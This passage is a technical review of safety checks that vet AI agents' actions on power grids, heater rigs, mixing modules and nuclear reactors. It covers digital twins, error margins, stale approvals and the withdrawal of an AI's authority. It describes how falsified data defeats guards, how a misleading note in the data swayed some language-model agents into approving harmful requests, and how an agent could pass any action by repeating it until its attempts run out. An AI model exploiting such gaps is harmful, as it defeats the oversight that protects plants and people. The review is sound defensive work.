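| Size of error, δ | False passes, wrong loads | False passes, wrong ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Even a 5% error in the ratings caused the check to pass a tenth of the harmful actions. These figures depend on which actions the agent proposes. A false pass occurs when an action breaks a true limit but stays within the modelled one, so an agent that often proposed borderline actions would get more false passes.

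Rafy observed no false vetoes at any size of error. For the ratings, this was again certain in advance, because the true ratings were always lower than the modelled ones, so any action that broke a modelled limit also broke the true one. The load errors went both ways and could have caused false vetoes. One possible reason they didn't is that Rafy may have chosen the harmful proposals as in the main experiment, from the eight worst actions available. Few of the rejected actions would then have been close enough to a limit to be safe under the true loads.

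### Why wrong ratings did more damage

Suppose a line with a modelled rating of 100 MW supplies four substations that use 22 MW each. After the agent's action, the model predicts a flow of

4 × 22 = 88 MW,

and the guard approves the action.

If the line's true rating is 20% lower than the 100 MW assumed in the digital twin, the line can carry only 80 MW, and a flow of 88 MW overloads it by 8 MW. The safety check wrongly passes every action with a predicted flow between 80 and 100 MW.

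Now suppose that the rating is right but each substation's load may be wrong by up to 20%, or 4.4 MW, in either direction. An overload happens only if the four errors add up to more than 12 MW, out of a possible 17.6 MW. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over each substation's range, the chance of an overload is only about 0.7%, because when one substation uses more than measured, another often uses less.

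Rafy attributes the difference to cancellation, but the sizes of the errors also contributed. Every rating was wrong by the full δ, while the load errors averaged half of δ. Also, errors cancel only in quantities that add up on the same line. Random errors in ratings would not cancel, because an action is safe only if every line stays within its own limit, and spare capacity on one line does not protect another.

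Load errors on a real grid may cancel out less than Rafy's did. On an unexpectedly hot day, all four substations may use more power than the model assumes. If they share one error, anywhere between −20% and +20%, the line is overloaded whenever that error exceeds 13.6%, and the chance of an overload rises from 0.7% to about 16%. The 5.63% in the table could therefore be too low for a grid where demand at the substations rises and falls together.

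### The price of a safety margin

The guard can allow for this error by using stricter limits than the modelled ones, as the predictive safety filter does with constraint tightening. If the true rating could be up to 20% below the modelled one, the guard can treat the 100 MW line as an 80 MW line. It then vetoes the action predicted to put 88 MW on the line, and no rating error of up to 20% can cause a false pass.

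But if the modelled rating was right, that veto is false, and a fifth of the line's capacity goes unused. Rafy recommends such margins and notes that they would cause false vetoes, but does not measure how many.

The experiment hints at how restrictive a safety margin would be. In the test with ratings 20% too high, Rafy excluded 159 of 1,000 trials because the grid was already outside its true limits before the agent acted. A guard with a 20% margin would always apply those same lower limits. In about 16% of trials, it would classify the grid as unsafe from the start, even if the ratings were correct. It would then reject doing nothing, along with every action that did not bring the grid fully back within the stricter limits.

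Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured the trade-off directly on a different kind of grid, a simulated local distribution network with 26 solar installations. The operator limits how much power the installations may export, and an agent asks to raise that limit. Too much export pushes the voltage more than 5% above its normal value, which counts as harmful. The guard uses an AC model, so it can predict voltages. The table shows the results when the guard required the predicted voltage to stay a little below the 5% threshold. The middle column covers cases in which the records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase, meaning the wrong one of the three separate conductors that carry the grid's current.

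| Margin below the voltage limit | Safe requests rejected, correct data | Harmful requests approved, wrong phase in records | Harmful requests approved, deliberately falsified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 42% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 51% | 13% | 71% |
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 22% |

The 1% margin removed the false passes caused by the honest mistake, but it also rejected every safe request. This happened because Xia deliberately chose requests close to the limit, and every safe one was within 1% of it. On a grid operating far from its limits, a 1% margin would reject almost no safe requests. But operators most want an agent's help when the grid is close to its limits, which is when a margin blocks the most useful actions.

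Another way to add a margin is to simulate higher demand instead of taking a fixed percentage off the rating. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods*, part of the competition software's documentation, suggests repeating the simulation with demand raised in steps up to 10% and choosing the action that stays within the limits longest. For the 100 MW line, planning for 10% more demand has the same effect as lowering the rating by about 9%. This check would have approved the 88 MW action, because the flow with 10% more demand is 96.8 MW, and so would have missed the 20% error in the rating.

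A more accurate rating reduces the need for a margin. *Probabilistic Dynamic Line Rating with Line Graph Convolutional LSTM* (2025) compares fixed ratings with cautious daily forecasts on a model of the Texas grid. Both overstated the lines' true capacity about equally often, but the fixed ratings led to higher costs and more wasted renewable power. A forecast can lower the rating on hot, still days, when a line can safely carry less power, and raise it on other days. The FERC rule moves in this direction by requiring US operators to adjust near-term ratings for forecast air temperature.

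### Corrupted and outdated data

A twin starts its simulation from a state estimate, so an attacker who falsifies the data behind that estimate can also make a harmful action look safe, without touching the model. The agent usually works from the same data, so the false data can mislead both the agent and the check, just as an error in a shared simulator can. This weakness affects any twin-based check, including those for chemical plants.

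Grid operators have software that compares overlapping measurements and flags inconsistent ones. It catches many faulty instruments but can miss false data that are consistent with each other. Xia included such tests in the guard, but it still approved 95% of harmful requests when data from the solar installations were falsified. Asking the same source for fresh readings barely helped because those were also false.

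Readings from a separate source helped much more. Xia's improved guard reads the voltage from up to four customer meters that do not depend on the suspect data, adds the rise that the model predicts, and requires

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ voltage limit.

Suppose the limit is 1.050 times the normal voltage and the model predicts that the requested action will raise the voltage by 0.015. The falsified estimate of the present voltage is 1.030, so the ordinary guard predicts 1.045 and approves the request. The improved guard adds the predicted rise to the meter reading of 1.041, gets 1.056, and rejects the request. It can also carry out part of a request and compare the actual change with the predicted one before approving the request in full.

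With these additions, the guard approved 3.1% of harmful requests instead of 95%. It also rejected 22% of safe ones, because meter readings contain errors and the requests were very close to the limit.

How the guard used the readings also mattered. Xia set two versions to the same target rate of false vetoes. The version that checked the meters directly approved about 8% of harmful requests, while the version that fed the same readings into the state estimate approved 32%, because the estimate blended the true readings with the false ones.

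The improved guard was still vulnerable to falsified data designed to defeat it. An early version used one input from the suspect source to predict the rise, and it let through 87% of harmful requests. After Xia replaced that input with the operator's own settings, the figure fell to 20%. Independent meters are therefore not enough if any other part of the calculation relies on data an attacker can change.

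Outdated records cause similar trouble without an attacker. In one test, part of the network had moved to a different supply route, but the records still showed the old one. A guard without the consistency tests approved 44% of harmful requests. With the tests it approved none, but it also rejected every safe request and would have kept doing so until someone corrected the records. Independent meters helped less when the records listed an installation on the wrong phase, because the meters' own phase labels come from those records. In that case, the improved guard still approved 12% of harmful requests.

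Xia also tested three Claude models from Anthropic as the agent, without a guard but with access to the independent meters. They read the meters in 89 to 100% of episodes, and none of their decisions caused a violation in 174 harmful requests with falsified data. A simple script that relied on the estimate approved all of them. But a misleading note among the data led two of the three models to approve a few harmful requests in full. The models were also cautious with safe requests, releasing only 68 to 76% of the extra power, while the improved guard, paired with the script, released 96%. An agent with independent measurements can evidently catch many errors in a shared model, but the guard shouldn't let the agent decide whether to check for them, because a misleading note can sway the agent.

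Independent readings take time to collect, and Xia estimates that an on-demand meter reading takes minutes. The simulated grid, like the acetone plant, did not change during the wait, but on a real grid, demand and sunshine could change enough to make the reading out of date.

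## Laboratory rigs, where the plant moves while the check runs

A real plant keeps changing while an agent writes a proposal and software checks it, so the plant may have left the checked state by the time the command arrives. In the acetone-plant tests, Vyas and Mercangöz avoided this problem by pausing the simulated clock. In their earlier tests of agents on small laboratory heaters, which cannot be paused, the delay affected the results. With colleagues, they also studied a mixing unit and a stirred-tank reactor, but only in simulation.

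### Two heaters and their twin

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (July 2025), Vyas and Mercangöz tested an agent on two small teaching kits, each with an electric heater and a temperature sensor. A fan cooled one heater throughout to imitate a fault. The agent had to hold the average temperature of the two heaters at a target by setting each one's power between 0 and 0.3 watts.

Their general design is the loop described earlier: the agent proposes an action, a twin simulates it and a validator checks the result. If the validator rejects the action, another program turns the reasons into new instructions and the agent tries again. This step is called reprompting.

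The heater experiment used a simpler version. The language model itself was instructed to calculate the temperatures 30 seconds ahead. The validator then tested whether the action would bring the average closer to the target and whether both powers were in range. When the attempts ran out, the software applied the best action available instead of switching to a fallback.

Vyas and Mercangöz built a digital twin of the heaters because results on the rig were hard to reproduce. The twin replaced the real heaters in some runs, but it did not check commands before they reached the real heaters. The software paused the twin while the language model worked, whereas the real heaters kept running. The reprompts and temperature errors in the table are for the agent that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

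| Measure | Real heaters | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per decision | 34.2 s | 12.5 s |
| Reprompts because of the predicted temperature | 39 | 19 |
| Reprompts because of power out of range | 20 | 0 |
| Average temperature error, agent | 1.03 degrees | 0.62 degrees |
| Average temperature error, conventional controller | 0.76 degrees | 0.21 degrees |

The agent was slower on the real heaters than on the twin, needed three times as many reprompts, and held the temperature less accurately. Delay can't be the whole reason for the larger error, and the real heaters were evidently harder to control for other reasons too, because the conventional controller has no language model to wait for and its error grew by 0.55 degrees between twin and rig, compared with 0.41 for the agent. The decision times may also cover different language models, since several ran on the twin.

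Few reprompts do not necessarily mean good control. On the twin, two small Llama models from Meta needed only 8 and 12 reprompts, but their temperature errors were more than three times those of GPT-3.5. Their validators probably accepted poor proposals.

In a separate test without equipment, the agents had to find routes through 180 randomly generated state machines, which are maps of operating modes and the permitted moves between them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always found a valid route within five reprompts, while a small Llama model succeeded on only 30% of the largest maps.

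### Drift during a decision

The heaters keep their last power setting while the language model deliberates. In one simulated run that Vyas and Mercangöz report, the temperature rose by 0.53 degrees in 27 seconds. At that rate, the drift during an average decision on the rig is

0.53 ÷ 27 × 34.2 ≈ 0.7 degrees,

and during the longest decision, which took 73 seconds, it is about 1.4 degrees. A cold heater drifts much faster because it loses little heat to the room. With the paper's values for mass, heat capacity and heat loss, a heater that starts at room temperature on full power warms by about 4.4 degrees in 34 seconds.

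Suppose the heaters' average temperature is 0.5 degrees below the target, and the agent proposes to keep heating. The validator approves, because more heat would bring the average closer to the target. Before the command arrives, the average rises by 0.7 degrees to 0.2 degrees above the target, so more heat now increases the error. If the target were a trip limit instead, the approval would be a false pass.

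Reprompting made the delay longer. On each new attempt, the language model received fresh sensor readings, which no longer matched what it had expected. Vyas and Mercangöz report that this mismatch often led to more reprompts, during which the heaters drifted further.

The language model was also bad at predicting temperatures. In the same simulated run, its prediction for 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 degrees too high, almost five times the drift during an average decision. It sometimes ignored heat losses and sometimes treated the whole 30 seconds as a single step. A validator relying on such a prediction could reject heating that the plant needed. A numerical simulation would avoid these mistakes, which is a good reason not to use a language model for the rollout.

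An earlier experiment showed that correct decisions can come too late. Vyas and Mercangöz (2024), in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, asked an agent to keep one of these kits between 25 and 27 °C for 40 minutes by switching the heating on and off. There was no twin, and the validator only tested whether each decision followed the switching rule. GPT-4 made only 128 decisions, about one every 19 seconds. After reprompting, 96% of them were right, but the temperature was outside the range for 1,337 of the 2,400 seconds, the worst result of the four models. With GPT-4o mini, only 90% of decisions were right, but the temperature was outside the range for 931 seconds.

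Vyas and Mercangöz blame GPT-4's slowness, which left old commands running too long, but speed doesn't explain all the results. GPT-4o got almost all of its 554 decisions right, and the temperature was still outside the range for 1,174 seconds. The switching rule was partly at fault. A heater keeps releasing stored heat after it switches off, so switching it off only at 27 °C will cause an overshoot even if the agent follows the rule perfectly.

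### A clogged pipe in a mixing module

*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, May 2025) tested the full loop, including a simulator, on a mixing module in which three tanks fill with liquid and then empty one after another into a fourth. Both the plant and its twin were simulations. The agent had to notice a clogged pipe from the sensor readings and raise the pump's power to compensate.

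The twin simulated the agent's proposed valve and pump settings, and a script tested the result against fixed rules. The plant and the twin apparently took their fault settings from the same file, so the twin already included the clog. The simulated plant advanced only when the program sent it an action, so a slow decision did no harm.

Success meant agreement with a list of 15 expected actions. Gill and colleagues described the plant to the agent in three different ways.

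| Description of the plant | GPT-4o, correct actions | GPT-4o, reprompts | GPT-4o mini, correct actions | GPT-4o mini, reprompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 15 | 1 | 13 | 6 |
| Simulation code | 12 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Engineering diagrams | 14 | 5 | 13 | 9 |

The score does not measure how much danger an error caused. In all four of its errors, GPT-4o left out a pump action, and raising the pump's power was the remedy for the clog. Gill and colleagues ran each combination only once because they had set the language models to give the same answer each time.

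In the written design, an emergency procedure or a person takes over when the agent runs out of attempts, but the program sends the agent's last proposal to the plant even though the script has rejected it. This is a serious weakness because, on real equipment, an agent could get any action past the check by repeating it until its attempts run out.

### From detection to action

The 2026 follow-up by Vyas and colleagues, *From Detection to Action*, included more faults and repeated each test ten times. It recreated a laboratory mixing module in software and added the stirred-tank reactor described earlier, so it again used no hardware. The monitoring software identified each fault for the agent, so the experiment tested the agent's choice of remedy but not its ability to diagnose faults.

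The tests on the mixing module covered five faults: a failed pump, a weakened pump, a clog, a leak and a faulty sensor. GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in all 50 runs with a fault, and GPT-4o mini in 41. The paper's totals, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, apparently include ten runs without a fault. On the reactor, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o mini in 23.

These figures understate how often the reactor stayed safe. A run counted as a success only if the agent found an acceptable action within five reprompts. Otherwise, a fixed fallback policy took over and the run counted as a failure, even if the reactor kept working.

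The repeated runs show when a validator's feedback helps. With GPT-4o mini, reprompting corrected every error that arose from a failed pump, a clog or a leak. With the faulty sensor, it fixed only two of the six runs that needed it. The agent kept switching to a bypass pipe although the normal route still worked. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck, reprompting fixed none of the six runs where GPT-4o mini's first proposal failed. Reprompting GPT-4.1 mini always worked for the same fault, though it took about two reprompts on average.

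Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback corrects occasional slips but not a basic misunderstanding of the fault. This matters more when the plant keeps moving during the check, because each useless attempt takes time that the fallback may need.

### What small rigs can show about a full plant

None of these studies used a numerical simulator to check commands for real equipment. The heater experiments used real equipment but had no separate simulator in the check, while the mixing-module and reactor studies used a simulator to check commands for a plant that was also simulated. Together, the studies show that the parts of a forward-simulation check can work and that delay is a problem, but they don't show how well a complete check would protect a physical plant.

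Automated laboratories come closer to a complete check. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes software that copies the current state of a laboratory's twin and runs the agent's commands on the copy before any equipment moves. In *Self-Building Labs* (2026), every command to the equipment passes through safeguards that an agent builds with a calibrated twin. Both papers mostly cover handling tasks, such as moving a robot between workstations. Bench equipment mostly stays where it is while the check runs, so delay matters less there than in a heated vessel.

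The heater rig has one target, very little power and no trip, and a mistake puts the temperature off by only a degree or two. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that its slow behaviour and narrow operating range do not represent an industrial plant. If a vessel 5 degrees below its temperature trip warmed at the heaters' rate of 0.02 degrees a second, the agent would have about 250 seconds to act. If the vessel warmed ten times as fast, it would trip after 25 seconds, which is less time than an average decision took on the rig.

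In one respect, though, the rig is harsher than a plant, because the agent set the heaters' power directly and nothing corrected the temperature between decisions. In Alhazmi's chemical plant and the acetone plant, the agent changes setpoints, and automatic controllers keep correcting the process while it deliberates. Vyas and colleagues recommend this division of work in their tutorial. They consider cloud-hosted language models fast enough for slow supervisory tasks, where a decision can take tens of seconds. This protection is lost when a fault leaves a controller with no capacity to respond, for example when a cooling valve is already fully open.

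The language models used (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and the small Llama models) are all far behind those of late 2026. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes and need fewer reprompts, but a model that reasons at length may take longer over each answer. Even a faster model would not remove the delay. In the reactor study, one request for an action took two to three seconds, while a whole run took 43 to 52 seconds.

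### Predicting the state at the moment of execution

Control engineers compensate for slow calculations by starting from the state they expect when the calculation ends. *NLOptControl* (2020), a software tool for control problems, does this with a fixed allowance for the calculation time. A forward-simulation check could run the model under the current settings for the expected delay, then apply the proposed action in the model. On the heater rig, this could remove most of the 0.7-degree drift, because the software has access to the heaters' current power level.

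In *VLASH*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used this method on real robots, including one that played table tennis against people. Their software works out where the robot will be after the movements it has already ordered and plans from there, but it does not predict the ball's motion. *FutureRTC* (2026) criticises a method of this kind because it ignores changes in the robot's surroundings. The same problem arises in a plant if a leak starts during the delay, or if the model omits a leak that is already there.

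The length of the delay is hard to predict. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) attributes the variation in robot systems to network traffic, compute scheduling and command queues. Decisions on the heater rig took between 11 and 73 seconds. If the software allowed for the average of 34 seconds and a decision took 73, the heaters would drift almost 0.8 degrees beyond the predicted state, which is more than the drift the allowance was meant to correct.

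One solution is to execute each action at a time fixed in advance, late enough for nearly every decision to be ready. The prediction then covers a known period, but every response is slow. *ASAP-MPC* (2024) warns that slow updates make a controller less able to handle disturbances and plant-model mismatch.

Another option is to do most of the computation early. *Real-Time Nonlinear Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control With Horizon-Tail Relaxations* (2026) solves the slow part of a control problem from a predicted state, then finishes with a shorter calculation once the real measurement arrives. A safety check could likewise run its long rollout in advance and repeat only a brief test just before execution.

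### Expiry times and fallbacks

An approval can also have an expiry time. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, calculate it as

margin ÷ average recent change per time step,

up to a fixed maximum. They count an approval's age from the measurement behind it, because the plant has been changing since then. Suppose a heater is 1 degree below a limit and its temperature is changing by 0.02 degrees a second. The approval expires 50 seconds after the measurement. An average decision on the rig would leave 16 seconds in which to act, while the longest would arrive after the expiry time.

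Shraga and colleagues tested the method on five simulated software systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler, but not on a process plant. Without expiry times, between 3.4% and 24.7% of initially correct approvals were wrong eight time steps later. Expiry times reduced this range to between 0 and 1.8%. The formula gives no guarantee, because a sudden change can push the system past its limit before the approval expires. The formula can also reject actions that are still safe.

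A fresh test at the moment of execution can be more selective. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for agents that manage computer systems. It examines the facts that make an action safe, rather than whether anything has changed. Measurements in a plant change constantly, so a check that rejected every change would block every command. Software could instead take a new reading just before it sends the command and confirm that the margin is still as large as the approval assumed.

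If an approval expires or the agent runs out of attempts, the plant needs a safe fallback. Keeping the last command is simplest, but it caused the drift on the heater rig. Switching off would be safe for the heaters, while a reactor might need less feed or more cooling. The fallback also needs time to work, so Gill and colleagues call for a limit on the total time spent looking for an action. If a reactor would trip in five minutes and the fallback needs three minutes to prevent the trip, the agent has two minutes for all its attempts.

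## Nuclear reactor twins that test their own validity

Even a prompt approval is unreliable if the twin no longer matches the plant. Nuclear engineers have worked on software that detects this by comparing the twin's predictions with the plant's later behavior. If the two differ too much, the software stops using the twin's advice and moves the reactor to a safe state.

An early design was the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC), which researchers at North Carolina State University and several partners developed in the early 2020s. NAMAC recommends actions to reactor operators and contains no language model. Its twins are neural networks trained on simulations of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), in which two pumps push liquid sodium through the core to cool it.

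### Separate twins for diagnosis and prognosis

Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, tested the first version on one kind of accident, in which a pump loses speed and the fuel heats up. The temperature at the centre of the hottest fuel must stay below 685 °C, but no sensor measures it. NAMAC therefore works in four steps:

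1. A diagnosis twin estimates the fuel temperature from the sodium temperature at three places.
2. A strategy inventory lists ways to speed up the second pump, each with a final speed and a fuel temperature at which to start.
3. A prognosis twin predicts the highest fuel temperature over the next 200 seconds under each strategy.
4. A strategy assessment subtracts that prediction from 685 and recommends the strategy with the largest margin.

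If no strategy stays below the limit, NAMAC recommends a scram, the nuclear term for an emergency shutdown.

The training data came from 1,024 simulated runs. The first pump fell to half speed over 50 seconds in every run, and only the second pump's response varied. For the main test, the simulator reproduced the same fault and paused after ten seconds while NAMAC computed its recommendation. NAMAC recommended raising the second pump to 150% of its normal speed at once and predicted a peak temperature of 664.1 °C. The peak in the simulator was 655.5 °C, and it would have been 698.8 °C without any action.

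The prediction was 8.6 degrees too high, an error on the safe side. But the acceptance standard allowed each twin a typical error of 5%, or about 30 degrees, which is more than the predicted margin of 20.9 degrees. A twin could have met this standard and still approved a strategy that broke the limit.

### Outside the training range

Lin and colleagues then changed how fast the first pump slowed down. When it slowed at the same rate as in training, NAMAC always classified the outcome correctly as safe or unsafe, even if the pump's final speed was different. When the pump slowed more gently, NAMAC misclassified a small share of cases, including some safe outcomes it classed as unsafe. When the pump slowed faster, NAMAC predicted a safe outcome in a significant share of cases that were actually unsafe. These false passes were a particular problem in the most severe accidents. In a separate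 test outside the training range, the prognosis twin's error exceeded 30 degrees no matter how strictly the network had been trained.

NAMAC's design includes a discrepancy checker to catch such errors after an action has begun. But Lin and colleagues left it out when they tested NAMAC outside the training range, so those tests can't show whether the checker would have acted in time.

*Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2021) describes a second version of the twins, trained on a wider range of faults and built with recurrent networks, which take account of recent history. The new prognosis twin predicted the fuel temperature's whole path, not just its peak. Its typical error was 1.7 degrees on the set of simulations that supplied its training data, and 4.4 degrees on a set in which the second pump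 also sped up at different rates.

The change made the diagnosis twin more sensitive to noise. When Lin and colleagues added 0.1% random noise to one of the sodium temperatures, the recurrent version's typical error rose from about 1.4 degrees to about 14. The same noise barely affected the simpler network it replaced.

The new version also judged strategies by reactor power and the load on the second pump, as well as by fuel temperature. Each second of a predicted run earned 5, 1 or −10 points on each measure. NAMAC added up the points over 250 seconds and averaged the three totals, so good results could make up for dangerous ones. Suppose strategy A takes the fuel above 685 °C for 20 seconds, earning −10 points a second for temperature, but otherwise earns 5 points a second on every measure. Strategy B earns 1 point a second on all three measures throughout. A scores 1,150 and B scores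 250. Lin and colleagues chose the points only to demonstrate the method, but a real system would need to rule out strategy A before it compared any scores, as the twin in the acetone plant does by ranking trips first.

### The discrepancy checker

After an operator accepts a recommendation, the checker compares the predicted paths of reactor power and fuel temperature with the observed ones. For each, it calculates

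discrepancy = root-mean-square error ÷ value at the start,

and it orders a scram if either result exceeds 10%. The first check came 100 seconds into the simulation and the second at 200 seconds. In the main demonstration, both discrepancies stayed below 1%, so the reactor kept running.

Lin and colleagues also ran 46 pump faults of different sizes and speeds. The errors grew sharply when the pump lost all its torque and when the loss was fast. In the three most extreme cases, one of the discrepancies exceeded 10%, which would have led to a scram.

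The 10% limit was only for demonstration, and it is far too loose for fuel temperature. The fuel starts at about 606 °C, so the root-mean-square error has to reach about 61 degrees before the temperature test triggers a scram. If the gap between prediction and observation grew steadily from zero, it would be about 105 degrees by then, because the small early errors lower the average. If the prediction stayed near 606 °C, the fuel would be at about 711 °C, well above its temperature limit. The test on reactor power might trigger a scram sooner. It would be better to measure the error against the 79-degree margin between the starting temperature and the temperature limit.

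The timing is also a problem. In the 2020 test without any action, the fuel reached its peak 53.5 seconds after the fault began. In the 2021 demonstration, the fault began at 10 seconds and the first check came 90 seconds later.

The "observed" fuel temperature is an output of the diagnosis twin. If a sensor fault misleads that twin, the checker may miss a real discrepancy or find one that isn't there. The same program also produced the training data and simulated the reactor in the tests, so the tests measured how well the networks imitated the program, but not how accurately the program models EBR-II. Engineers had compared the program with real loss-of-flow tests at EBR-II, but any effect it lacks would be missing from both the simulated reactor and the twins, and the checker would find no discrepancy.

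The 2024 paper *Using Generative AI to Implement the Discrepancy Checker* explores GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this role in a preliminary feasibility study. Comparing an error with a limit doesn't require a language model, so a more plausible use is explaining alarms to the operator, which the study also tried.

### Residuals and thresholds

*Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) treats the discrepancy checker's task as a general problem, that of keeping a twin valid while the plant it represents changes. A common method, according to *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), is to replay in the model the control actions that the plant actually received and compare the responses. The difference at time t is the residual,

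r(t) = measured value − predicted value.

Residuals are never exactly zero, because instruments are noisy and models are approximate. Engineers record them during normal operation, calculate their mean m and standard deviation σ, and raise an alarm when

|r(t) − m| > k × σ.

The choice of k is a compromise between false alarms and late detection. Take the leaking vessel from the start, whose level falls 0.3 percentage points a minute faster than the model predicts. Suppose its normal residuals average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the software tests them once a minute. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, the results are:

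| k | Threshold | False alarms | Time to detect the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | about 4 a day | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 2.0 points | one every 11 days | about 7 minutes |
| 5 | 2.5 points | one every 3 years | about 8 minutes |

A high threshold does little harm here because the drain and the leak together take 50 minutes to trip the vessel. It would matter much more in a process that trips within seconds. Real residuals tend to stay high or low for a while, for example when the weather changes, so engineers should measure the false-alarm rate instead of relying on the formula.

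The table assumes that the software compares the measured level with a prediction made when the drain began. If the twin instead resets to the measured level every minute, each new prediction is wrong by only 0.3 points, which is below all three thresholds. The leak may then go undetected while the twin appears accurate. A twin that updates itself therefore needs to keep some older predictions for comparison.

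A threshold on the residual also doesn't measure how much the error matters. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* warns that a model's prediction error may be only weakly related to how well the whole system performs. An error of 5 degrees is harmless when the plant is 80 degrees from a limit but serious when it is 6 degrees away.

A single large residual also doesn't reveal its cause, which may be a wrong model, a broken sensor, or, as in Alhazmi's plant, a disturbance that was not included in the model's inputs. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Twins for Health Monitoring to Support Advanced Control* (2025) treats residuals as symptoms from which software can diagnose faults in components and sensors. For example, if one thermometer disagrees with the twin while flow, power and the other temperatures agree, the thermometer is probably faulty. A failing pump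 would disturb several of these readings together.

### Why the alarm comes late

A residual measures how far a prediction was from what happened, so it can't reveal an error before the error has affected the plant. Suppose one of a reactor's two pumps is weakening, and an agent proposes raising the other from 100% to 150% of its normal speed. The twin predicts that the fuel will stay at 610 °C, below the limit of 685 °C, so the action passes the check. The alarm threshold for the residual is 6 °C.

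In the real plant, the pump starts to cavitate above 130%, meaning that vapour bubbles form in it and reduce the flow. The twin omits this effect. Once cavitation starts, the fuel heats up by 1 degree a second.

| Time | Pump speed | Predicted | Actual | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100% | 610 °C | 610 °C | 0 |
| 20 s | 130% | 610 °C | 610 °C | 0 |
| 26 s | 139% | 610 °C | 616 °C | 6 (alarm) |
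| 95 s | 150% | 610 °C | 685 °C | 75 (limit) |

The alarm leaves 69 seconds to slow the pump or shut the reactor down, which is probably enough. If the fuel heated by 10 degrees a second, the alarm would leave only 6.9 seconds. A test run only every 100 seconds would miss the problem in both cases.

When the check approved the action, the residual was zero. It would have been zero even after years of operation at normal speed, because cavitation has no effect there. Small residuals are evidence that the twin is right about the conditions the plant has been in, but very little evidence that it is right at 150% speed. The statistical error bounds described earlier have the same weakness if all their data come from normal speeds.

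Software can partly make up for this by measuring how far a proposed action would take the plant from the twin's training data. Lin and colleagues found that errors in their diagnosis twin tended to grow with a distance of this kind, although the correlation is based on only four datasets. Wang, Lin and Dinh (2024) include data coverage in a method for judging whether NAMAC's interacting twins are trustworthy. A check could refuse any rollout that leaves the covered region, but in a severe accident it might reject every useful action.

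The agent could also carry out the action in stages, as Xia's power-grid guard can. If it raised the pump to 115%, then 130%, then 135%, and waited for the residual after each step, it would detect the cavitation while the pump could still slow down safely. An emergency may not allow enough time for this.

### Withdrawing the AI's authority

NAMAC responds to a large discrepancy with a scram. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more gradual response for a transportable reactor of about 100 kilowatts that may have to run without a crew on site. Rotating drums around the core control its power. One side of each drum reflects neutrons back into the core, and the other absorbs them.

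The design divides authority among three tiers. A learned model proposes drum movements. The second tier compares the model's predictions with the reactor's state and, if the error exceeds a threshold, demotes the proposal so that it can't be carried out. The third tier, a simplified physics model with certified error bounds, runs about 100 variations of the proposed action and can veto it. Unlike in NAMAC's points system, a high rating from the learned model can't outweigh a broken limit.

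As the reactor moves into conditions that the physics model is not certified for, the prediction error should rise and the learned model should lose influence. The third tier would then apply its most cautious limits and drive the core towards a verified subcritical state, in which the chain reaction dies out. Conventional protection and a human supervisor remain as backups.

Most of this is still a plan. The table separates what Grosvenor and colleagues have demonstrated from what they intend to build for the reactor.

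| Part of the design | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detailed neutron calculations | agree with published reactor benchmarks |
| Detection of abnormal behaviour | small prototype |
| Control of the drums | small prototype in simulation |
| Demotion when prediction error rises | planned |
| Physics model with certified error bounds and a veto | planned |
| Automatic move to the safe state | planned |

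For the detection prototype, Grosvenor and colleagues trained a network on records of normal operation in a small reactor, then added artificial disturbances to the temperature readings, heat removal and power. The network's anomaly score rose during each disturbance and fell afterwards. The researchers call the test a sanity check, and conventional detectors also caught many of the disturbances. Of the four ways of calculating the score that they compared, the best measured the distance from the nearest normal examples rather than the prediction error. The plan, however, relies on prediction error to demote the learned model.

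The drum controller uses model predictive control with a simple single-temperature model, and apparently the same equations simulate the reactor. If so, this is another matched twin, and the prototype can't show what happens when the twin loses validity.

The plan also assumes that the prediction error will rise as the reactor leaves familiar conditions. The pump example shows that the error may stay at zero until the damage has begun. The physics tier might still veto the action in advance, but however many variations it runs, it can do so only if its equations include the missing effect.

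The value of withdrawing the AI's authority also depends on the fallback. A reactor has a clear one in a subcritical state, although the fuel still produces heat from radioactive decay and needs cooling. Shutting down a chemical plant at every false alarm would bring its own risks. A milder first step would be to block the agent's new commands and leave the automatic controllers running.

Restoring a controller's authority can take much longer than withdrawing it. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) describes a learned controller for a reactor whose equipment wears out over months and years. If a person or a monitoring program judges that the controller can no longer run the worn plant adequately, the plant has to go offline while engineers update the model. The twin in that study was less accurate during changes in power than in steady operation, because its designers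 built it for long-term maintenance decisions. A twin that is valid for one purpose may therefore not be valid for another, so its residuals need testing under the conditions in which the agent will use it.

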